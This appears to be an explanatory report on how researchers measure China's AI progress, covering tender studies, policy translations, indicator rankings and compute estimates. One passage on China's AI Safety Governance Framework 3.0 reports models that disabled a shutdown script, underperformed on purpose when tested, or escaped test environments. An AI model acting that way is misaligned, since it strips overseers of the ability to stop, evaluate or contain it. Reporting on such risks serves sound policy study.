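Investment data are good for questions about startups. They can show whether young companies in a country are raising money, which industries attract it and how much goes to a few firms. In 2025, for example, 28 deals were worth more than $1 billion each. Patents are good for tracking AI inventions in particular industries and finding out who owns them. An official worried about leaks from gas wells could use the clusters to find the companies with relevant patents. A trade negotiator could use foreign filings to see which markets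 Chinese AI companies are preparing to enter.

Both kinds of record can also help a government considering whether to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The deal data can show how many Chinese funding rounds had an American investor, but usually not how much of the money was American.

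## What can translated Chinese documents and military tenders show?

Deal and patent records miss most of what China's military buys and reveal little about what the Chinese government intends, so CSET uses documents to study these questions. It translates Chinese plans, standards and white papers, and it has collected thousands of tenders, the public notices in which the Chinese military asks for bids or announces who won a contract. A document is good evidence that a particular body wrote something, but any conclusion beyond that takes more inference.

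### How CSET chooses and presents translations

CSET translates documents that analysts choose or outsiders request, so its catalog reflects the interests of English-speaking policy researchers. Counting the documents would not show what the Chinese government cares about most. CSET has translated documents as different as China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, a Beijing city policy on using AI in industry, the budget of an engineering academy, and export rules that could have complicated a sale of TikTok.

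CSET's thematic summaries give each document's Chinese title, publication and translation dates, and a short description. The dates are worth checking because translation times vary. CSET translated one technical document on generative AI in five weeks, but a draft standard on data labeling took nearly 19 months. Wording also needs care because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. An "AI *anquan* standard" might deal with accidents, hackers or banned political content.

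All three come up in China's standards for generative AI. CSET (2025) summarized its translations of them in December. Their main author is TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document that names more than 30 risks and sets out how companies must check their training data and their models' output. Some of the risks, such as bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar in any country, while others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about Chinese history and politics. The document also requires a security check on the hardware and software behind a model, which the committee added after an October 2023 draft.

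TC260 then turned this document into a draft national standard, published in May 2024. It finished the standard in April 2025 and made it public two months later. That April it also finished two related standards, on data labeling and training data, but by December 19 CSET had not found the full public text of either. The English translations of those two, completed in October and November 2025, are of drafts that TC260 had already replaced, so they show what the drafters proposed in 2024 but not what the standards now require. CSET also doubts how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

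The other example is a white paper on trustworthy AI from July 2021, which CSET translated within seven weeks. According to CSET (2023), its authors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, and from a research arm of the online retailer JD. They recommended protecting data by training models without gathering everyone's data in one place, and by adding random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. They also wanted more legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence.

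The white paper shows that experts close to the ministry gave this advice in public, but not that the ministry took it. CSET names the author of each paper in its summaries, which is useful because the same list includes a report from a private market research firm.

| Document | What it establishes | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation in force | The government ordered something | Companies obey |
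| Draft standard | Drafters proposed a rule | The final rule is similar |
| Think tank white paper | Experts gave certain advice | Officials agree with it |
| Budget | An agency planned to spend money | It spent the money as planned |
| Request for bids | A military unit wanted a product | Somebody can supply it |
| Contract award | A buyer chose a supplier | The product works and is in use |

### Other translation projects

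Several other groups also translate Chinese documents. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, published a full English version of China's 2017 national AI plan 12 days after the plan came out, and CSET still cites that translation. Interpret: China, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pairs translations with expert commentary. In his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese articles and essays as well as policy. Readers can find more disagreement among Chinese writers there than in the official texts.

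*Introducing the China Policy Document Navigator* (Naughton and Yang, 2025) describes a much larger University of California database, with more than 46,000 Chinese documents on science and technology policy from 2011 through 2022, along with hundreds of five-year plans. The team picked the most important plans by hand, copied the rest from government websites, and used a language model to sort them. Because the collection runs from national ministries down to cities, researchers can follow a policy as it spreads. Local AI policies surged after the 2017 plan and soon covered subjects such as farming and health care, while quantum computing policy stayed more concentrated around a few research centers.

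A count like that is more informative than a count of CSET's translations, because the team tried to collect everything. But the database stops in 2022, so it can't show how officials reacted to ChatGPT and its successors.

### What the military said it bought in 2020

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, began with 66,207 notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as China's military is called, and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. They narrowed these down in three steps:

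1. They kept the 18,354 public notices that announced a contract for equipment.
2. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", which left 523.
3. They read those and removed 180 that had little to do with AI. "Learning", for example, had brought in contracts for military education.

The remaining 343 contracts were 1.9 percent of the public total. The researchers sorted them by hand into seven uses and, according to CSET, checked the sorting with an AI research assistant. About 35 percent were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, 18 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 11 percent for maintenance and logistics.

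The notices contain few technical details, so Fedasiuk and colleagues largely had to accept the label "intelligent" without verifying it. The cheapest item was a $1,300 "intelligent" alarm. The researchers acknowledge that they often could not tell whether a vehicle flew itself or had a remote pilot.

Their best-known figure is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It comes from multiplying the military's estimated equipment budget by the AI share of contracts:

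$86 billion × 0.019 = $1.6 billion

This assumes that AI contracts are as large, on average, as other equipment contracts. The researchers call the result a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But the AI contracts with a published price averaged only $240,000, which would put all 343 at about $82 million. If other equipment contracts tend to be larger, the estimate is too high. It also depends on which buyers are counted. About one in 20 contracts from the PLA's five main service branches was for AI, and using that share would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion. The true figure could well be in the low billions, as the study concludes, but these contracts can't establish a minimum.

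### Who supplies the military

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They found candidates with a keyword search, then used a second keyword list and an OpenAI language model to classify each contract separately as AI-related or not. A person decided the cases where the two disagreed. The second list includes common words such as "data", "analysis" and "experiment", so the model and the human reviewers probably did most of the filtering. The definition of AI-related is also broad, covering anything that "may involve" AI systems, including data collection. The team checked a subset of the model's work by hand but did not report precision or recall, although CSET publishes both for its classifiers of safety papers and AI jobs.

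1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues focused on the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. Of the top 15 winners, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the military. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", which won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Their products include the TB-001, a large military drone that Defense One (2025) described as one of the first known complete military systems supplied to the PLA by a company not owned by the state.

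A company counted as a nontraditional vendor if it didn't report being owned by the state. Chinese companies often hide their ownership, and McFaul and colleagues say many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the government. The label therefore doesn't reliably show how much of the supply is private.

Public notices also overstate the role of newcomers. The PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies it has not worked with before, while established suppliers can also win secret or invitation-only contracts. The data still show that many new companies sell AI to the Chinese military, and that most of the vendors and research institutions in the study are not under US sanctions. These findings are useful to export control officials even without knowing what share of all military AI these suppliers provide.

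The study is weaker on growth because its records for January through April 2023 are incomplete. Between the remaining eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent (the report gives 16 percent). The monthly average was 43 contracts in the earlier study and 119 in this one, but the difference doesn't measure growth since 2020 because this study used a wider definition and a different collection of notices.

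### What the military asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests for bids rather than awards. They used a similar mix of keywords and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, and the model also translated them. They read a large subset, checking the original Chinese, and concentrated on command, intelligence and targeting. They did not count requests by type because some were too vague to classify and others covered several uses.

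Many of the requests were for systems that help officers make decisions. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, or tools to make and detect deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues noticed many requests for ways to find ships and submarines, which they read as an attempt to offset American naval strength. Budgets were mostly small, and many units wanted delivery within three to six months.

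| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of record | Contract awards | Contract awards | Requests for bids |
| Period | April–November 2020 | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 |
| AI-related records | 343 | 2,857 | More than 9,000 |
| Records with a price | 205 | 2,090 | – |
| Average price | $240,000 | $256,000 | Mostly small |

Requests outnumbered awards by about three to one in 2023 and 2024. That ratio doesn't measure how often requests succeeded, because one purchase can produce a notice of intent, a call for quotes and a formal tender, and the PLA may never publish the award.

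Secrecy probably affects requests more than awards. The 2020 collection also lists classified notices, but gives little information about them. Twelve percent of award notices were confidential or secret, compared with 30 percent of bid solicitations and 52 percent of statements of requirements. If the PLA still works this way, its public requests leave out a good part of what it is seeking, and probably the most sensitive part. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems.

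### From a purchase to a capability

A request shows that a unit wanted something. For the military to gain a capability, a company has to deliver a product that works outside a demonstration, and troops have to learn to use and trust it. Probasco and colleagues say they don't know whether the requests led to working systems. The short deadlines and small budgets suggest that the requests were for experiments, many of which fail.

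CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics discussed the obstacles to using AI. These articles are a useful check on the tenders, because a military that buys AI widely may still struggle to use it. They also need to be read with some caution, since an officer who complains about poor equipment may want a bigger budget.

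Outsiders have had trouble checking tender evidence. A researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, used PLA tenders to argue that the military was turning to Chinese hardware. Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents in response and confirmed, in a report in BusinessWorld, that organizations tied to the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips, but it could not verify all the tenders.

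CSET has also used the requests to argue for tighter limits on exports of American computing power, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). Requests that name Nvidia or AMD are strong evidence that Chinese units want American chips, but weaker evidence of how much a ban would hold the PLA back, because that depends on what it could buy instead.

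### What happens when the documents disappear

In spring 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a journal database that CSET has since lost access to, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data company, restricted what foreign clients could see about Chinese firms. That May, The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tank studies, including CSET's work on military purchasing, had helped prompt the restrictions. Publishing findings from open Chinese records may therefore contribute to restrictions on those records.

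Access has not recovered. Naughton and Yang say that Chinese authorities now release far fewer documents and have taken some older ones offline. The requests in the wish list study are also no longer online. Probasco and colleagues did not cite them, partly because they are sensitive, so readers have to contact the researchers to ask about a source. In 2021, by contrast, CSET posted its raw contract data for anyone to download.

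This makes trends hard to interpret. If public requests for submarine detection fell by half next year, the PLA might have lost interest or started hiding its requests. The notices that remain public would be those that officials don't mind foreigners reading. Copies saved before the restrictions are still good evidence about the period they cover, but they can't show what has changed since.

### Is the Chinese state aiming at artificial general intelligence?

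Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do nearly all the mental work people can. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", a label that fits any capable chatbot. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Whether that statement announced a national AGI effort depends largely on how one translates the term.

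In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas and colleagues at CSET reviewed Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China's public claim to be working toward AGI is genuine. Papers are better evidence for this than speeches because they record what researchers do, but they can't show how high the goal ranks among the leadership's priorities.

Policy documents mostly point to more practical aims. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the party's AI+ plan as an attempt to use AI to upgrade the economy, society and government. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* indexes 40 official documents from July 2017 to October 2026. None has general intelligence in its title, and some cover uses such as software and weather services. But the index is about governance, so it could easily miss a research program.

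Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but are less convinced about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

On balance, the Chinese state wants more capable and more general AI, but the documents don't show that it has made human-level AI a national goal with a budget and a deadline. A plan that gave a ministry the task and the funding would be much better evidence of such a goal than another speech. Military tenders are little help because a unit that wants a product in six months is not running a long-term research program.

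### How seriously does it take loss of control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. TC260 has addressed it in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* and has issued a new version every September since 2024. China Media Project (2024) noted that the first version already covered the possibility that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from people. CSET's AGORA collection includes the English text of version 1.0, so readers can compare it with later versions.

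In 2025, Version 2.0 called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for "circuit breakers" to stop a system in extreme situations. It also added a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the shift a "major leap" in a commentary that China Daily quoted.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete. It describes models that, according to industry reports, disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee also added a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The preface says that AI has already begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether this outruns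 their ability to predict and control it.

Small changes in translation can alter a document's meaning. The summary printed with *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says the framework warns that AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese text says the trend has already appeared.

The framework is not binding, as Wen Yuheng, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that regulators can still use it as a standard for judging companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as a way for China's internet regulator to stay influential without rushing out new laws.

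Analysts also ask whom the framework is for, since it may be little more than diplomacy if it is mainly for foreigners. All three versions have official English translations, but Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic, because TC260 released the 2025 version at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and because the first version led to Chinese standards. The 2026 version came out at the same annual event.

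In CSET's reading, which looks less encouraging, the generative AI standards mainly reflect the leadership's worry about content the party finds objectionable. The two readings are compatible because they concern different documents. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules and that Beijing gives development more weight than risk. In version 3.0, TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

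In mid-November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further than the framework. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down. In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable.

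Loss of control now appears to be an accepted subject in official Chinese policy writing, and concern about it appears to have grown since 2024. How much the state would give up to prevent it is still unknown. Analysts should learn more about that from the next standards than from stronger wording. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a list of standards to carry it out, and it has since completed some on labeling AI-generated content. A binding standard that made companies test whether their models shut down on command would show that officials were willing to place burdens on companies. Foreign analysts would need to see the final text, but TC260 has recently withheld some final texts from the public for months.

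## How do other projects measure AI, and do they agree?

Several organizations besides CSET publish figures comparing countries' progress in AI. Four of the best known are Stanford University, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the OECD and the research group Epoch AI. China is far ahead of the United States on some of their measures and far behind on others, mostly because the projects count different things.

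### Four projects and what they count

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, supplied many of the earlier figures on patents, investment and jobs. Its staff mainly assemble other people's data, including Epoch AI's list of AI models, so it has no unit of measurement of its own. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the United States still produces more of the top models, while China leads in the number of papers and citations. In March 2026, the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one.

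That percentage is hard to interpret. The 2025 edition based the same comparison on Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers and each model gets a score similar to a chess rating. If the new figure also comes from Arena, and the top score was about 1,500, the lead was about 40 points. People would then prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

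The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by how many highly cited papers they produce. Its Critical Technology Tracker covers 74 technologies, including several kinds of AI, and counts the 10 percent of papers in each with the most citations over a five-year period. China came first in 69 of the 74 for 2021 to 2025, according to *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in The Strategist, the institute's own commentary site. In the previous update, China was first in 66.

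A total like 69 of 74 gives every technology equal weight and ignores the size of the lead. A country narrowly ahead in 69 technologies and far behind in five would get the same total as one far ahead in 69.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Policy Observatory, also called OECD.AI. It mainly records policy initiatives, which range from national strategies to small training programs. Governments supply much of the information. By 2023 the collection had more than 1,000 initiatives from about 70 countries and territories. The OECD sensibly does not rank countries by number of initiatives, since a government could raise its count by splitting one program into five. The website also has charts of AI investment, jobs and research that use data from outside suppliers, and a separate monitor of AI incidents.

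Epoch AI keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centers. The model database includes only models whose existence is reliably documented, which leaves out most secret models. Stanford HAI counts the models that Epoch marks as "notable". Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists several criteria for notability, and a model needs to meet only one, such as having more than 5,000 citations or a high training cost, for which the main threshold is $1 million. A model that cost $2 million to train can therefore count the same as one that cost $200 million.

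Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate estimates of how many AI chips companies sell, who owns them and who uses them. Ownership and use differ because developers often rent chips.

### How a composite ranking works

Some projects combine many indicators into one score per country. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, had 42 indicators in its 2024 version and lets users choose how much each one counts.

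To make such a score, an analyst first puts every indicator on the same scale, for instance by giving the highest country 100 points and the others a proportional number. The analyst then multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up:

score = papers × weight + investment × weight + talent × weight

Here is an example with two invented countries. The points are in parentheses.

| | Country A | Country B |
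|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40,000 (100) | 20,000 (50) |
| Investment | $12 billion (30) | $40 billion (100) |
| AI researchers | 8,000 (80) | 10,000 (100) |
| Score if papers count for 60% and the others 20% each | 82 | 70 |
| Score if investment counts for 60% and the others 20% each | 54 | 90 |

Country A ranks higher if papers get the most weight, and Country B ranks higher if investment does. Equal weights would put B ahead by 83 to 70, but choosing equal weights is also a judgment about what matters.

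The scale can also reverse the order. Suppose a third country joins the ranking with $400 billion of investment but few papers or researchers. The investment points fall to 3 for A and 10 for B, so with equal weights A now beats B by 61 to 53, even though neither country has changed.

The United States and China are in a similar position to these two countries, since China publishes more papers and the United States attracts far more private investment. A composite ranking of the two mostly reflects how its makers weight papers against investment, so a policymaker will usually learn more from the separate indicators.

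### Do they agree about the United States and China?

The table shows recent results on five measures. The Next Web (2026) reported the citation shares from the AI Index, and the last row comes from Epoch AI's study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

| Measure | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers, 2021–2025 | ASPI | China first in 69 of 74 technologies |
| Share of citations to AI papers | AI Index | China 20.6%, United States 12.6% |
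| Notable AI models, 2025 | AI Index, using Epoch AI's data | United States 50, China 30 |
| Best model, March 2026 | AI Index | United States ahead by 2.7% |
| Computing power of the largest US site and one of the largest in China | Epoch AI | United States ahead by about 14 to 1 |

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, may help explain why the projects disagree. China led this field in ASPI's previous update, and ASPI saw a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in it, according to Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner*. Yet American developers had the best model in Stanford HAI's comparison and built more of the notable models.

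Part of the difference might come from how ASPI credits papers. ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker* (2024) explains that the institute divides each paper among its authors, then divides each author's share among their institutions. If four authors work in Beijing and one in Boston, China gets 0.8 of a paper and the United States 0.2. But China is also well ahead in highly cited computer vision papers in CSET's Research Almanac, which gives every country full credit. The crediting rule therefore probably affects the size of China's lead more than which country is ahead.

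The different time periods don't explain the disagreement either. ASPI's count covers five years and the model count covers one, but China's model count was even lower the year before, at 15.

Epoch and ASPI disagree mainly because they count the work of different people. Universities write most AI papers, while companies built nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to the 2025 AI Index. A company that trains a leading model and keeps its methods secret adds one to Epoch's count and may add nothing to ASPI's. A Chinese university laboratory with ten highly cited papers on image generation adds to ASPI's count but may have no model in Epoch's.

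Both results can therefore be correct. ASPI's count is more useful for finding where people are doing a lot of influential public research. To see who has strong AI systems now, the model comparisons are better, although a figure from March 2026 is already old for this field.

ASPI believes its tracker's counts point to a country's future level in a technology, though it says they don't measure the current level. But publishing does not guarantee skill in engineering or manufacturing, or success in the market, as one researcher points out in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*. The researcher gives the example of advanced aircraft engines, where China ranks first in research.

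Some apparent disagreements are only reporting errors. The Next Web reported that Chinese organizations had filed 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, while Stanford HAI put China's share of newly granted AI patents at 74.2 percent. The lower number matches the share of granted patents for 2023 in the previous edition of Stanford HAI's report, so it is probably a year out of date and describes grants rather than filings. The Machine Herald (2026) contrasted the private investment figures with $912 billion from Chinese state guidance funds, but that amount seems to cover every industry, since the estimate for AI companies alone is $184 billion.

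Agreement between projects can also be misleading. If Stanford HAI and Epoch AI both report that the United States built more notable models, their reports count as one piece of evidence because they use the same data.

### Measuring a data center from space

Most of the projects rely on published records. Epoch AI also estimates quantities that companies don't disclose, especially computing power, or compute. These estimates matter for comparing countries because, in a count of data centers, a small office building full of servers counts the same as a site with a million AI chips. The AI Index lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that number alone doesn't show how much AI the country can train or run.

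For its November 2026 study, Epoch chose a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe how they estimated its compute from satellite images and public sources:

1. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can use.
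2. They excluded the northern part of the campus, which had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The other four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use. At one building, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. Colored "ghosts" around some of the fans suggested that the blades were turning.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use.

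This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Cottier and Bye converted these into H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, and got about 81,000 for the whole site.

Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts current power at 170 megawatts rather than 286. The figure is lower because one of the four buildings had not opened yet and Epoch assumed that only about 76 percent of the server space was in use. With all four buildings open, the same assumption gives 217 megawatts (76 percent of 286), almost exactly what Epoch expects by late December.

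The 76 percent comes from a report on the whole Horinger area, which includes other data centers. If Huawei's buildings were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch allows for more uncertainty than that, giving a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 36,000 and 141,000.

Even so, the main finding is fairly safe. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute. Epoch's central estimate for Horinger is about 7 percent of that, with a range of 3 to 12 percent. Epoch would have to be wrong by a factor of about 14 for the two sites to be equal.

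Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei could have supplied the chips. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would need only about 11 percent of that total. This makes the result more plausible, but the check isn't fully independent because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

H100-equivalents also simplify the comparison. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the unit compares chips by their peak operations per second. Memory and the connections between chips also affect how fast a real system runs, so two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ in what they can do.

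Chip production is a better guide to the gap between countries than a comparison of individual sites. Epoch AI thinks two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, and China could also spread its chips over many smaller sites. Epoch projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia that year. China can also use imported chips, which Epoch tracks through customs records, but smuggled chips are harder to count.

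### What Anthropic's disclosure says about outside estimates

Estimating how much compute a developer used to train one particular model is much harder, because there is no building to photograph. The unit here is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. When a developer doesn't publish this number, Epoch AI looks for the size of the model and its training data, or for the number of chips and how long they ran. The first approach uses a standard approximation:

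training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula includes only the active ones.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that this count includes training done after a model has learned to predict text.

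Replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained how his own estimate for the Opus 4 series of Claude models had gone wrong. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on what it would cost Anthropic to run the models for customers. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them. After Anthropic's announcement he lowered these to about 450 billion and 60:

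- Before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10^26
- After: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 0.7 × 10^26

Together the two changes cut the total by a factor of four, though neither is enormous. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, a smaller model also needs fewer tokens, so an error in the model's size affects the total twice.

Random mistakes would make estimates too low about as often as too high. If they were typically too high, the estimators probably shared a mistaken assumption, perhaps that a better model must have used more compute. Epoch AI estimated the compute for several Claude models from their benchmark scores, including 3.6 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That method will overestimate the compute used by any developer that has found unusually efficient ways to train.

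Epoch inferred some models' compute from their benchmark scores. A researcher studying how closely compute predicts those scores should leave these models out, because including them would make the analysis circular.

Epoch AI warns users about uncertainty by labeling an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" if within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. It labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative", so the true number could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. Kaplan's statement does not prove this estimate wrong, partly because Opus 4 came out in 2025. But the range is too wide to show whether the model crossed a legal threshold of 10^26 operations.

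A little information from the company can narrow the range a lot. In March, Willison (2025) posted a correction from a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From such comments, Epoch estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, which is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

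Kaplan's statement is less specific because it gives an upper limit for "most" models rather than a number for each. Nesov thinks Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Spending data reveal little about the compute used to train any single model, because companies also use compute to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the quarter's spending.

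Company data can be hard to compare too. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, after OpenAI published its own. The evaluation group METR has since used OpenAI's figures to study the pace of progress. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Faisal also reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of AI tests. Later training had improved them in ways that pretraining loss does not measure.

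These errors matter most when governments want to use compute to control AI. backslashN worried that an agreement that monitors only large groups of chips would fail if a dangerous model needs less compute than people thought. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26 operations. A threshold might therefore work for a while, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient.

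Epoch's estimates are most reliable when it can observe something physical. Its range for Horinger is within a factor of about 2.3 of the central estimate, compared with a factor of 30 for a speculative training run. Satellite images can show that a country has built a large data center, but not what its owner trains there.

### Does leading on an indicator bring any advantage?

Andrew Lohn argues in CSET's September 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* that a country could lead on every measure of AI and still gain little from its lead, even if all the estimates were exact. He writes that developing or deploying better AI is only the start. The AI then has to give its owner a specific competitive advantage, and the owner needs a plan for turning that advantage into something worth having, such as profit or a military victory, while opponents try to prevent it.

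Better software for finding submarines helps a navy only if it has enough sensors in the water, and an opponent may respond with quieter submarines or decoys. Even if the navy finds every submarine, it may lose a war that depends on missiles or fuel. An indicator based on papers or chips would not measure any of these factors.

Lohn looks at eight types of competitive advantage, using examples from chess, sports, finance and cybersecurity. He concludes that better AI can be decisive in some competitions but can also make little difference or even do harm. He expects bottlenecks unrelated to AI and adaptation by opponents to limit the number of decisive cases. A lead in AI may also be too small or too brief to matter much. The 2.7 percent gap between American and Chinese models could be an example, although a small difference in average performance might hide a large one on a task that matters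 to an army.

He also describes six "theories of victory", or ways of trying to win. Three are dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will; denial, in which one side stops the other from reaching its goals; and cooperation, in which both gain. He considers dominance the main American approach so far, but export controls on chips are a form of denial.

The right indicator depends on whether a government is pursuing dominance or denial. The size of the lead is important for dominance, but for denial it matters more whether the other side has enough compute for its purpose. Epoch's estimate for Horinger suggests that Huawei is far behind in compute, and Cottier and Bye attribute its weaker chips to the export controls. But 81,000 H100-equivalents could be plenty for planning supply routes or analyzing satellite photographs. To judge whether the controls are working as denial, an official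 would need to know which military uses they are supposed to prevent and how much compute each one requires.

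## How well have forecasts built on these data done?

CSET has used statistical models to identify the research clusters most likely to grow and asked crowds to predict figures such as trade totals and visa counts. In practice, its first growth model was right about only one in ten of the clusters it flagged. The crowd beat simple trend lines in an early test, but that test covered just 16 questions from an unusual period.

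### How the first growth model worked

The model grew out of FUSE, a program that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2017 to give analysts early warning of new technologies from papers and patents. Dewey Murdick, later CSET's director, was the program's first manager. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) then presented a method that could cover every field of science at once.

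Klavans and colleagues looked for clusters whose share of the world's publications would grow at least 8 percent a year over the next three years, which CSET calls extreme growth. They measured growth from the cluster's peak share. If a cluster is at its peak now, its share must grow 26 percent in three years to qualify. If its share has fallen, it must first return to the peak. In one of their examples, a cluster's share grew 14.8 percent a year for three years but only 6.3 percent a year from its earlier peak, so it didn't count. They took the threshold from business analysts, who traditionally look for markets growing 10 percent a year, and lowered it to 8 because scientific publishing as a whole grows about 2 percent a year.

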